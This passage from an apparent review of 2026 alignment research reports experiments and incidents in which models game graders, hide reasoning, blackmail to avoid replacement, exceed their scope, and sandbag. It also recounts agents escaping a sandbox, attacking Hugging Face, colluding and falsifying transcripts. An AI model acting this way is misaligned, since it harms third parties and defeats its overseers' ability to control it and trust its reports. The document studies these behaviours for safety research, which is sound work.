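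Astra attacked outside targets far less often when the prompt stated the limits explicitly. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the prompt didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the prompt explicitly ruled out internet access. Astra was evidently using the text of the rule, at least here. But it also often suspected that the environment was simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much that suspicion affected its actions. A model that believed its targets were fake might ignore a vague limit and still obey an explicit one.

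### Reasons that the chain of thought leaves out

The reason a model states can be real without being the most important one. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) tracks one kind of unstated reason, metagaming, through o3's training. Metagaming is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model's behaviour, rather than about the task itself. It increased while OpenAI trained o3 to solve problems, before any safety training, and the share of samples that mentioned an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%. This increase was much larger than the one from anti-scheming training, so rules against deception aren't the main source of such thoughts.

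Schoen and Nitishinskaya then compared a late version from this stage with the o3 that OpenAI released after alignment training. The changes differed from test to test. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples. On questions where a high score would supposedly lead OpenAI to remove some of the model's abilities, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. But in a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

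The last result may be a clear success, or o3 may have learned to act well because of the grader and stopped writing about it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell which happened. Metagaming also occurs in ordinary users' conversations, in about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

Even a complete chain of thought can be hard to read. Apollo's researchers had access to o3's raw reasoning for about six months and found it full of words such as "vantage" and "overshadow" in odd places, with many connecting words missing. One transcript was about as long as *Macbeth*. In some, the model considered several courses of action at length and then took one without saying why. o3 already reasoned this way before the anti-scheming training.

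### The fall in monitorability with GPT-6 Astra

A chain of thought is monitorable to the extent that a reader can tell from it what the model did and why. To measure this, OpenAI has a second model read the reasoning and answer questions about it. For example, testers may add a hint to the prompt and ask the second model whether the hint influenced the answer. By this measure, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, as of September 2026, was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning.

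The main cause is that Astra writes less. Its reasoning is shorter and more often empty or nearly so, and most of the gap disappears when it writes more. The gap persisted in two of the tests. In one of them, the testers add a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave seemingly independent grounds for them. Oddly, Astra's final answers acknowledged such influences more often than Sol's did, so the information wasn't entirely lost. Still, if a patient's opinion can change an answer without appearing in the reasoning, so can the model's suspicion that it is being tested, and the reasoning can cite the policy instead.

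Astra is also much better at controlling its reasoning than Sol or GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI tests this by asking models to follow arbitrary instructions about the chain of thought, such as writing only in lowercase letters, while they solve a problem. A low score is desirable, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't directly reward Astra for what its reasoning contained, and is still looking for the cause of the increase. The test only measures whether Astra can control its reasoning when asked, so the result doesn't show that Astra disguises its reasoning unasked.

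These changes make the methods of the anti-scheming study less reliable. Its strict count of covert actions includes only cases where the model writes that it intends to deceive, and its editing experiment removes written thoughts about being tested. Neither method works well on a model that often writes almost nothing. Astra can also do much more without written reasoning than earlier models could, so a short chain of thought doesn't mean it had little to consider.

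In one Apollo Research scenario, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Astra mentioned being in an evaluation in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at its highest. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

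OpenAI has somewhat better evidence from rerunning 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra mentioned an evaluation in 9.6% of the runs and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had mentioned one, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement. As with o3, the model may still have behaved better because it suspected an evaluation without saying so. This is harder to check with Astra because it tends to write less.

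### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, OpenAI concludes that it needs ways of auditing alignment that go beyond the chain of thought. One such method changes a model's beliefs and watches what it does. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, fine-tune two copies of a model on invented news articles, textbooks and research papers. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that rewards honesty and a company leadership that wants tasks completed at any cost. For the other, the grader rewards completion and the leadership demands honesty. The measure is

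grader gap = (honesty when the grader rewards it) − (honesty when the leadership demands it)

In an invented example, if the first copy is honest 80% of the time and the second 30%, the 50-point gap means the model is mostly doing what it thinks earns reward. A model that is honest on principle should have a gap near zero, and one that obeys its developer should have a negative gap. Giving the grader and the leadership opposite wishes matters because a model that learned only that graders like honesty might become more honest just from reading so much about it.

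Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of o3 from before its safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. An early version kept its promise about equally often under both beliefs about what the grader rewarded, but a late version's honesty depended heavily on which belief it held. The same happened in the test on falsifying a log. To check the method, they measured a model before and after another group had trained it to exploit flawed rewards. In a test that used coding style instead of honesty, the gap between the model's behavior under the two beliefs rose from 33 to 86 points.

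Anti-scheming training started from the released o3, which had been trained further since then, so its gap may have been smaller. Measuring the gap in the released model, and again after anti-scheming training, would help to separate the two explanations of the thirtyfold fall. If the training taught o3 to follow AS1, its honesty should hardly change when it comes to believe that graders reward deception. It should become less honest if the training taught it what graders want, however often it cites the rule.

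## Training on explanations of a policy, compared with training on its application

Most of the training described so far shows a model how a safety policy applies to particular requests. A developer can also train the model on text about the policy, such as articles that discuss what it requires and why. A model that learns the reasons might behave well in situations the examples don't cover. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI tested this idea in the first half of 2026, and their results seem at first to conflict.

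### One set of preferences, two reasons

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict large amounts of ordinary text, and later fine-tune it on examples of good behaviour. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between the two, in which the model is trained on varied artificial documents that discuss the developer's specification.

They justify the extra stage by arguing that examples leave open what a model should learn from them, as the refusals did in the lock-picking case. To test whether documents can settle this, they taught two models the same arbitrary preferences but gave each model different reasons for holding them.

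In the fine-tuning conversations, the assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone might prefer cream cheese because it is cheap, because it is American, or for no further reason. Li and colleagues wrote one specification that based the preferences on affordability and another that based them on a liking for American things. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

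The copy trained on the affordability documents chose cheaper items in subjects such as art, transport and fashion, which never came up in the cheese conversations. The other copy endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but then given general fine-tuning without the cheese conversations showed these values less, so the documents alone don't explain the whole effect.

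This is good evidence that the reason a model has learned for a behaviour can affect how far the behaviour spreads. But the experiment gave the models no incentive to act against their new values, whereas a model has to follow a safety policy even when breaking the policy would help it finish its task.

### An agent that learns of its replacement

Li and colleagues therefore turned to agentic misalignment, in which an agent harms people to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model handles a company's email and learns that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning examples were single chat exchanges, with no tools or long inbox to read.

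The specification for this experiment explains why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why an agent with limited knowledge shouldn't reason that the ends justify the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The table shows how often two Qwen models misbehaved. The middle row gives the results when Li and colleagues imitated the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment, using examples that included a chain of thought.

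| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on examples with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The documents reduced misbehaviour a lot in Qwen2.5 and less in Qwen3, where the examples alone had already reduced it to 14%. Li and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000, and the difference on Qwen3 disappeared at the upper end, where both methods brought misbehaviour close to zero. They acknowledge that the documents may therefore add little when a developer does a lot of reasoning training afterwards.

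The documents reduced the number of examples needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and the type of example. That saving excludes the 41 million tokens of documents. The test also differs from the training in format but covers much the same subject, because the specification was written to give guidance on self-preservation. It would be more surprising if documents about self-preservation also made a model more honest about its code.

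On both models, training on documents and then on examples without a chain of thought worked better than training on examples with one. This matters for anyone who relies on a model's written reasoning, because if a model learned its rules from documents and then cited them without being trained on reasoning that cites them, its citations would be somewhat better evidence than those in the anti-scheming study.

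### More reasons or more rules

Companies disagree about how much a specification should explain. OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit rules, while Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants Claude to act and why, relies more on values and judgement. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches using three specifications with the same five core rules. One stated only the rules, another explained the values behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules and was as long as the version with explanations. The researchers used the same amount of training data for each.

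Both longer versions produced better-behaved agents than the bare rules. The explanations were better than the subrules at preventing what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. o3 did something similar when it treated a rule against deception as an instruction to lie. With the bare rules, policy misuse appeared in 20% of Qwen2.5's cases. Subrules reduced this to 12% and explanations to 2%. For Qwen3, the rate was 6% with the bare rules, 2% with subrules and 0% with explanations.

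Explanations may have helped because a model given only a rule has little to check a convenient interpretation against. But the results don't show that explanations are better than detailed rules in general. A developer with a long list of specific requirements, such as which drug doses a health assistant may discuss, can't expect a model to derive them from values.

### Practising on cases like the test

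Anthropic studied the same problem because its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. As evidence, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

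To reduce misbehaviour, the researchers first had Claude write thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the tests, then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on answers in which the AI turned down the unethical option. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across tests for blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
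| Similar dilemmas, ordinary good answers | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, answers that discuss ethics | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of the right choice made surprisingly little difference. Kutasov and colleagues got the better answers in the third row by adding instructions to the system prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. They deleted these instructions before training, as in context distillation. The AI made the same choice in both sets of answers, but with the instructions it devoted more of each answer to its ethical obligations. Without them, it might analyse the competing system's faults at length and then decline in one sentence to sabotage it.

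"Reasoning" here means the explanation in the visible answer, because the researchers had turned off the separate chain of thought in all these data.

The last row of the table comes from conversations in which the *user* has the dilemma. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude discusses the trade-offs and ways to speed up approval, but declines to pick a threshold because that decision belongs to the people responsible for the grid. No AI in these conversations is under threat or has a chance to blackmail anyone.

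The conversations were effective because of the final step in preparing the data, not because of their subject. In that step, Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit better. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly below the original 22%.

### Good test scores and poor audits

Kutasov and colleagues then ran an automated audit that covered many kinds of misbehaviour and was kept separate from the training. The models trained on imitation dilemmas did not improve on this audit, although they had nearly stopped misbehaving in the dilemmas themselves. Even training on the larger set of dilemmas gave worse results on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour than training on the 3 million tokens of advice.

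A model can learn to behave well whenever an inbox contains both a threat to replace it and a secret it could use as leverage. Like the triggered refuser, it is responding to a specific pattern, so the habit doesn't help when the temptation takes another form. The advice conversations don't contain this pattern, so if training on them improves the model's score, the improvement has to come from something more general.

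Results from Anthropic's released models are consistent with this. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on imitation dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence. Also, once a model has trained on a test, a low score no longer indicates how it behaves elsewhere.

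### Documents about Claude's constitution

Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on documents that discuss the constitution, written in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. They added fictional stories about AIs that behave well, many of them in ordinary situations such as a difficult conversation. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of the material was designed around the blackmail test. The rate was still falling when the set reached about 350 million tokens.

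Training on documents also taught the constitution's content better than training on the same material rewritten as questions and answers. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that this is because a model already learns facts from documents during pretraining, whereas a chat full of unfamiliar claims may teach it that the assistant makes things up.

The researchers considered whether the models had merely memorised the constitution. Models that recalled its content better also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had partly internalised the constitution. But these models were trained on different amounts of material, and training on more material could improve recall and behaviour independently.

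They also found that the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. The gap remained after fine-tuning on answers that followed the constitution, and even Opus 4.5 had it. This suggests that a model can know a policy well as a description of a character called Claude without fully adopting it.

The benefits lasted through further training. Kutasov and colleagues applied reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness to several versions of a small Claude model. The versions already trained on the documents continued to do better than the one that was not.

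Besides explanations, more varied prompts also helped. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the harmful requests in their reinforcement learning the same, but added tools the model didn't need and more varied system prompts, some describing circumstances in which helping would be acceptable. With these additions, the model improved faster on the dilemmas. As with the assistants trained under changing policies, variety in the prompt made a simple shortcut less reliable.

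### Fictional AIs and OpenAI's negative result

OpenAI's evidence is less encouraging. It builds on an experiment in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models behave badly because they have read so much about AIs that behave badly. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and made about 1% of the text artificial documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. The share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% on multiple-choice questions about such situations, and from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had generated no documents. The advantage was smaller but remained after ordinary post-training, which included safety examples.

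In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of these documents on a model the size of o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, another on 230,000 about AIs that choose badly, and a third on neither set. All three then received the same reasoning training on mathematics, coding and related questions. OpenAI left out safety training so it wouldn't obscure the documents' effect.

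On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. That order did not hold in seven chat evaluations. The copy that had read about good AIs and the copy that had read about bad AIs scored about the same on five of them, and both did at least as well as the copy that had read about neither. On a benchmark of concern for people's long-term well-being, the copy that had read about bad AIs did best. The three copies had similar average scores on agent tests, which included impossible coding tasks and some of the tests from the anti-scheming study.

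The documents had some effect in chat, but the effect didn't depend much on whether the AIs in them behaved well or badly. OpenAI suggests that reading about either kind of AI makes misalignment more salient, which could help the model learn good behaviour later. The documents might also make a model quicker to notice that it is being tested. Neither explanation requires the model to have adopted the values of the AIs in the documents.

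### Whether the two companies disagree

The experiments differ in nearly everything that could matter.

| | Li and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discuss a specification and its reasons | Discuss Claude's constitution, plus stories | Depict AIs making good or bad choices |
| Amount | 41 million tokens | Up to about 350 million | About 340 million |
| Later training | Examples that follow the specification | General chat, then safety training in some runs | Reasoning, with no safety training |
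| Main tests | An agent facing replacement | Blackmail and similar dilemmas, audits | Multiple choice, chat and agent tests |

The later training is probably the most important difference. Li and colleagues found that training on documents alone had much less effect than training on documents followed by examples of the behaviour they described. OpenAI's model never received such examples, so its result is roughly what we would expect from their findings. The model then went through a long stage of training on maths and code, where it had no occasion to use what it had learned from the documents.

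The content of the documents may matter too, but fiction can work as well as explanations can. Anthropic's stories were also fiction, and they reduced blackmail. They describe the character's inner deliberation in detail, but OpenAI's documents also give the AI's reasons for its choice, so the difference is one of degree.

The results agree on blackmail, the one scenario that all three groups used in some form. It was the chat evaluation in which OpenAI's copy with the good AIs behaved better than the copy with the bad ones, and Anthropic used related scenarios for most of its headline figures. The disagreement would have seemed larger if Kutasov and colleagues had looked only at blackmail and OpenAI only at its averages.

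OpenAI's result still shows that a developer can't assume a few hundred million tokens about well-behaved AIs will make an agent behave well after extensive reasoning training. OpenAI could test whether documents about a policy would do better by repeating the experiment with documents about its own Model Spec, an option it lists as untried.

### Broad improvement without an explanation

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, published by OpenAI in June 2026, provides evidence that rewarding good behaviour can produce broad improvements even if the model hasn't first learned the reasons for it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded a model for fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, without giving it any documents about the traits beforehand.

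The training data consisted of synthetic conversations in twelve fields. Each conversation had its own grading criteria, which served as a small policy that only the grader saw. In one conversation, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before a VIP visit in 50 minutes, which would require installing new firmware while most of the robots are working. An answer scores well if it suggests a workaround, limits any update to a few robots on their chargers, and states the remaining risk.

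The conversations made up 5% of the training, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mixture. The baseline model started from the same point and trained with the same computing power, but only on the standard mixture. On 53 evaluations that weren't built for this training, the new model did better on 44, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant.

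In a narrower experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced the 5% with conversations about health only, then tested the model on other subjects. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, though it still cheated often. Medical conversations contain no software tests to exploit, so the model can't have learned this by practising on similar cases. But on a general test of misalignment, the gain was 3.7 points and could easily have been due to chance.

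The improvement depended on the reward. With the original reward, the model improved significantly on seven of ten evaluations. When the researchers kept the same mixed-subject conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead, it did not improve significantly on any of them.

Part of the change was greater caution. The new model refused or partly refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of the time in everyday chat, compared with 1.5%. But refusals alone don't explain the improvement, because the new model still did better than the baseline on 19 of 20 evaluations when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only the cases in which neither model refused.

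The gains were smaller on realistic data. On the 16 evaluations that use material from real ChatGPT traffic, the average gain was 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 on the other 37. As in the anti-scheming study, the model may behave better partly because it recognises artificial tests.

The training also changed how the model responds to instructions in its prompt. When the researchers inserted a persona that encouraged careless medical advice before health conversations, the baseline's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the new model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. A persona that encouraged careful advice raised both models' scores by about 0.09. The new model could thus still benefit from a good prompt but was less affected by a bad one, which is close to what a developer wants when operators may change some rules but not others.

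In an outside replication, *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main effects on OpenAI's openly available GPT-OSS-20B with their own data, but found much weaker effects on other models. They suspect that their data weren't good enough to improve those models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

Jagadeesh's conversations and Anthropic's advice data both put a user in a difficult situation and favour an answer that weighs the considerations openly. Such an answer contains reasons, even if nobody has given the model a document that explains them. This may be why both datasets improved behaviour in unrelated tests. It also makes the contrast between teaching reasons and teaching behaviour less sharp than the titles of these works suggest.

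In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This summarises the team's experience and is not a measurement. But Anthropic had reported the successes with advice and constitution documents seven months earlier, so those successes evidently didn't solve the problem.

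### Comparisons with a policy in the prompt

Only Li and colleagues directly compared training on documents about a policy with a method that puts the policy in a prompt, and they left out that method's reinforcement learning. On Qwen3, the version without it caught up with the documents as the number of examples grew, so the complete method might well match them on that model.

Kutasov and colleagues showed that training answers can be far more effective when they are written using a system prompt. But that prompt was a few sentences about character, and they didn't test it against the constitution documents with equal amounts of data. Jagadeesh and colleagues call their method complementary to deliberative alignment but didn't compare the two directly. OpenAI's study of fictional AIs didn't include safety training as a comparison.

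None of the four studies includes a model that has a changing policy in its prompt during both training and use, as assistants built for operators with different rules do. They also don't include a swap test on a model that learned its policy from documents. The cheese models would be an easy place to start. Researchers could put the affordability specification in the prompt of the model that had learned to favour American things, then ask it to choose between an expensive American product and a cheap foreign one. If it picked the American product, the documents would have made its values hard for an operator to change. That would be useful for a rule against helping with weapons, but a problem for a rule about what a games studio may depict.

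## Compliance audits and incidents in released and internal models

People outside a company usually can't see how it trained a model, but they can compare the model's answers with the company's published rules. Companies also test their own models before release, and sometimes publish an account when a model causes harm. Unlike the training experiments, these audits and accounts rarely compare models that differ in only one stage of training, so they are better evidence of whether a model follows a rule than of why it does.

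### An audit against published specifications

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against three published documents: OpenAI's Model Spec, an early version of Claude's constitution, and the rules Google's DeepMind wrote in 2022 for a research chatbot called Sparrow. The test used 118 statements from these documents, such as one that tells the model to be "rationally optimistic". For each statement, GPT-4.1 invented test situations, such as a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement, and wrote matching requests. The researchers kept 20 requests per statement. A judge model then decided whether each answer complied with the statement.

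Ahmed and colleagues' main measure, three-way consistency, uses a developer's own model both to answer requests and to judge the answers against that developer's document. They consider this a minimum standard, since a model's answers should at least satisfy its developer's rules when the same model is the judge. Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%.

The models date from 2025 or earlier. The scores don't measure compliance in ordinary use, because the researchers chose requests that would draw out both good and bad answers. Google's score is especially hard to interpret, because the audit tested Gemini models against rules DeepMind wrote for Sparrow.

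Using a developer's model as the judge can hide violations. A model that misinterprets a rule when answering will probably misinterpret it the same way when judging. Suppose 20% of a model's answers break a rule because the model misinterprets it, and the judge repeats the mistake in half of those cases. The measured compliance rate is then 90% instead of 80%.

The judge can also be too literal. One statement in the Model Spec tells the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to admit its lack of expertise and give only generic advice. Judges marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, even though that is how one would prevent the harm. Most models scored badly on the statement even when the researchers averaged the verdicts of judges from three companies (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash). A developer that used such a judge as the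 grader in reinforcement learning would train its model to withhold CPR instructions.

Claude models complied with OpenAI's specification better overall than OpenAI's own models did. Anthropic presumably didn't train them on it, so much of what the audit measures must be good behaviour common to the companies' documents. A model can therefore score well without having learned anything from the specification it is tested against.

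The rule on refusals is more revealing because it is more arbitrary. OpenAI wanted refusals to be about one sentence long, with a brief apology and no preaching. GPT models mostly followed it, while Claude models often gave long refusals with commentary. OpenAI's training probably explains the difference, though a general preference for short answers would also produce it.

The audit gave the judge the relevant statement but gave the model under test only the request. This is only the half of a removal test in which the specification is left out of the prompt, so the audit doesn't show how much better the models would do with it included.

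### A removal test on working agents

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and its predecessors as agents with and without a confirmation policy, which requires the agent to stop and get the user's approval before certain actions, such as making a purchase. OpenAI trains Astra to follow this policy and includes it in the deployed agent's instructions. In the test, the agents worked in realistic office software, including email, web browsing and sales tools, on tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Each task could be completed safely. The table shows how often two of the models caused unintended outcomes with and without the policy.

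| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy more than halved the overall rate of unauthorised transactions for Sol and for each of two smaller models in the GPT-5.6 family. Without the policy, Astra made unauthorised transactions about as rarely as Sol did with it, so Astra's training seems to have had much of the effect that the policy had on Sol.

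These results are consistent with Sol reading the policy in its prompt and Astra having internalised it, but there are other possible explanations. Sol may become more careful whenever its prompt contains a long list of precautions. Astra may be more cautious in general, and the table counts only bad outcomes, so an agent that did very little would score well. A swap test would help with both models. OpenAI could give them a policy that waives approval for purchases under $50 and check whether they stop asking for it. An agent that had absorbed a general habit of asking would continue to ask even after the user had explicitly told it not to.

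### One model with several boundaries

OpenAI also trained Astra so that the company can apply a stricter refusal boundary to users it has flagged as potentially high risk. In cybersecurity, this boundary rules out most of the dual-use help that the standard policy allows. In biology, it extends safe completions to a wider range of dual-use requests.

OpenAI reports a safety score of 0.977 out of 1 for Astra on biology requests under the stricter boundary. Under the standard boundary, Astra scored 0.998 on severe requests and 0.970 on dual-use ones. Each score measures compliance with that boundary's own rules, so the similar scores don't show that the boundary makes no difference. Measuring how much the model's behaviour changes would require sending the same requests under both boundaries and counting the answers that differ.

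With this training, Astra should answer a question from one user and refuse the same question from another, as in a swap test. But a model trained on only two boundaries could do this without interpreting a policy, by learning two sets of habits and a signal that selects between them, much as the triggered refuser does. Testing it on a third boundary, described in words it had never seen, would show whether it can interpret a policy. A reliable switch may be enough for OpenAI's purpose, since OpenAI only needs flagged users to get the stricter treatment.

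OpenAI also loosens the limits for vetted security professionals through a programme called Daybreak Blue. With this access, Astra's completion rate for exploits that demonstrate a known weakness rose from 2.4% to 92%, but it still fully completed only 3.5% of arbitrary cybersecurity requests in a separate test. The programme thus greatly loosens the limits for some tasks and leaves them in place for others, as in PACT, which had a global policy beneath the adjustable one. But OpenAI also uses classifiers that can block an answer, so these figures may reflect changes outside the model.

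### Staying within the authorised scope

An agent may have to respect limits that its prompt doesn't state. OpenAI tested whether Astra would stay within several kinds of limit. The table shows how often each model crossed them. Both models ran at their highest reasoning setting in the first three tests.

| Test | How the agent learns of the limit | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked command | A reviewing model rejects the command and warns against similar ones | 5% | 0% |
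| Workplace warnings | The software denies access or cites a content policy | 64% | 19% |
| Honeypot | Nobody states it; the agent should leave the surrounding test systems alone | 55.4% | 0% |
| Strangers' messages | Other agents on a message board urge improper actions | 52% | 0% |

OpenAI wrote the first two tests after it finished training Astra. It developed the honeypot test after the Hugging Face incident and didn't build matching training environments, although it did penalise cheating in other tasks. The improvement therefore carried over at least partly to new situations. Astra still tried to get around about a fifth of the workplace warnings, most of which concerned minor matters.

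The coding tasks that OpenAI reran with Astra contain more serious examples. When a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, it found a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. In another task, Astra edited the deployment script to add an exception to a safeguard that allowed deployment only from the main branch of the code. OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to eagerness and partly to the model's assumption that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. That assumption would also explain why Astra attacked outside targets far less often in the AI Security Institute's tests once the prompt explicitly ruled out internet access.

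In those tests, Astra tried to ask for permission 81% of the time. But in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated replies, and it sometimes acknowledged in its reasoning that they were automated. A rule that only requires an agent to ask would not cover this failure.

Critics outside OpenAI point out that the largest improvements came on tests resembling the Hugging Face incident, and suspect that the company fixed the failures it had already seen without changing the underlying tendency. Some results support this suspicion. Serious flags on the rerun coding tasks fell by only about half, and flags for searching for credentials became more common. But the office tests don't closely resemble the incident, and without the confirmation policy, Astra's rate of unintended outcomes on those tests was less than a fifth of Sol's.

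The critics also object that models can easily recognise a honeypot as a test. Six days after publishing the results, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. The assumption that Astra attacked outside targets only because it knew they were simulated is also unsafe to rely on. The institute notes that in earlier real incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope.

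Testing before release may also miss a problem. The institute found no sabotage when it tested Astra on safety research. After the launch, the news site Transformer quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra was holding back on safety tasks it disliked. OpenAI itself had concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

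### Rules that held in the Hugging Face incident, and rules that did not

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models. The agents had to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. During the tests, agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

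METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The investigators found that agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

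OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case in which an agent stated its instructions correctly but let another agent's message override them. The agent planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but wrote in its chain of thought that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure and that its instructions covered only the assigned target. It paused until another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. It then treated the post as authorisation and continued, although OpenAI's ranking of message sources gives no authority to text that arrives through a tool.

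Some agents still observed other limits. One proposed politely emailing a dataset's owner to request access, and asked the others to consent or veto. Another agent rejected the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security). Some agents read the message board, called the activity unethical and refused to take part. A few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

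It is unclear how strongly the agents held to the rule against social engineering. Only one exchange was published, and agents that could already break into servers may have had little need to email anyone. The roughly 500 agents that used the message board without joining the attack did not necessarily refuse to join, since some may have run out of time or been busy with other work. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched never used the board, so their good behaviour shows little about how they would have responded to it.

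Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags, but a paper they had read about the test led them to believe that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsified passages.

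The agents spent days on a rule they thought would affect their score, while many of them recognised the limit on scope and ignored it. Similarly, the honesty of the late version of o3 in the study of contrasting beliefs depended on what it thought the grader rewarded. However, METR's interpretation of the agents' motives relies on their chains of thought, and the investigators had to leave much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

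### How far the training reached

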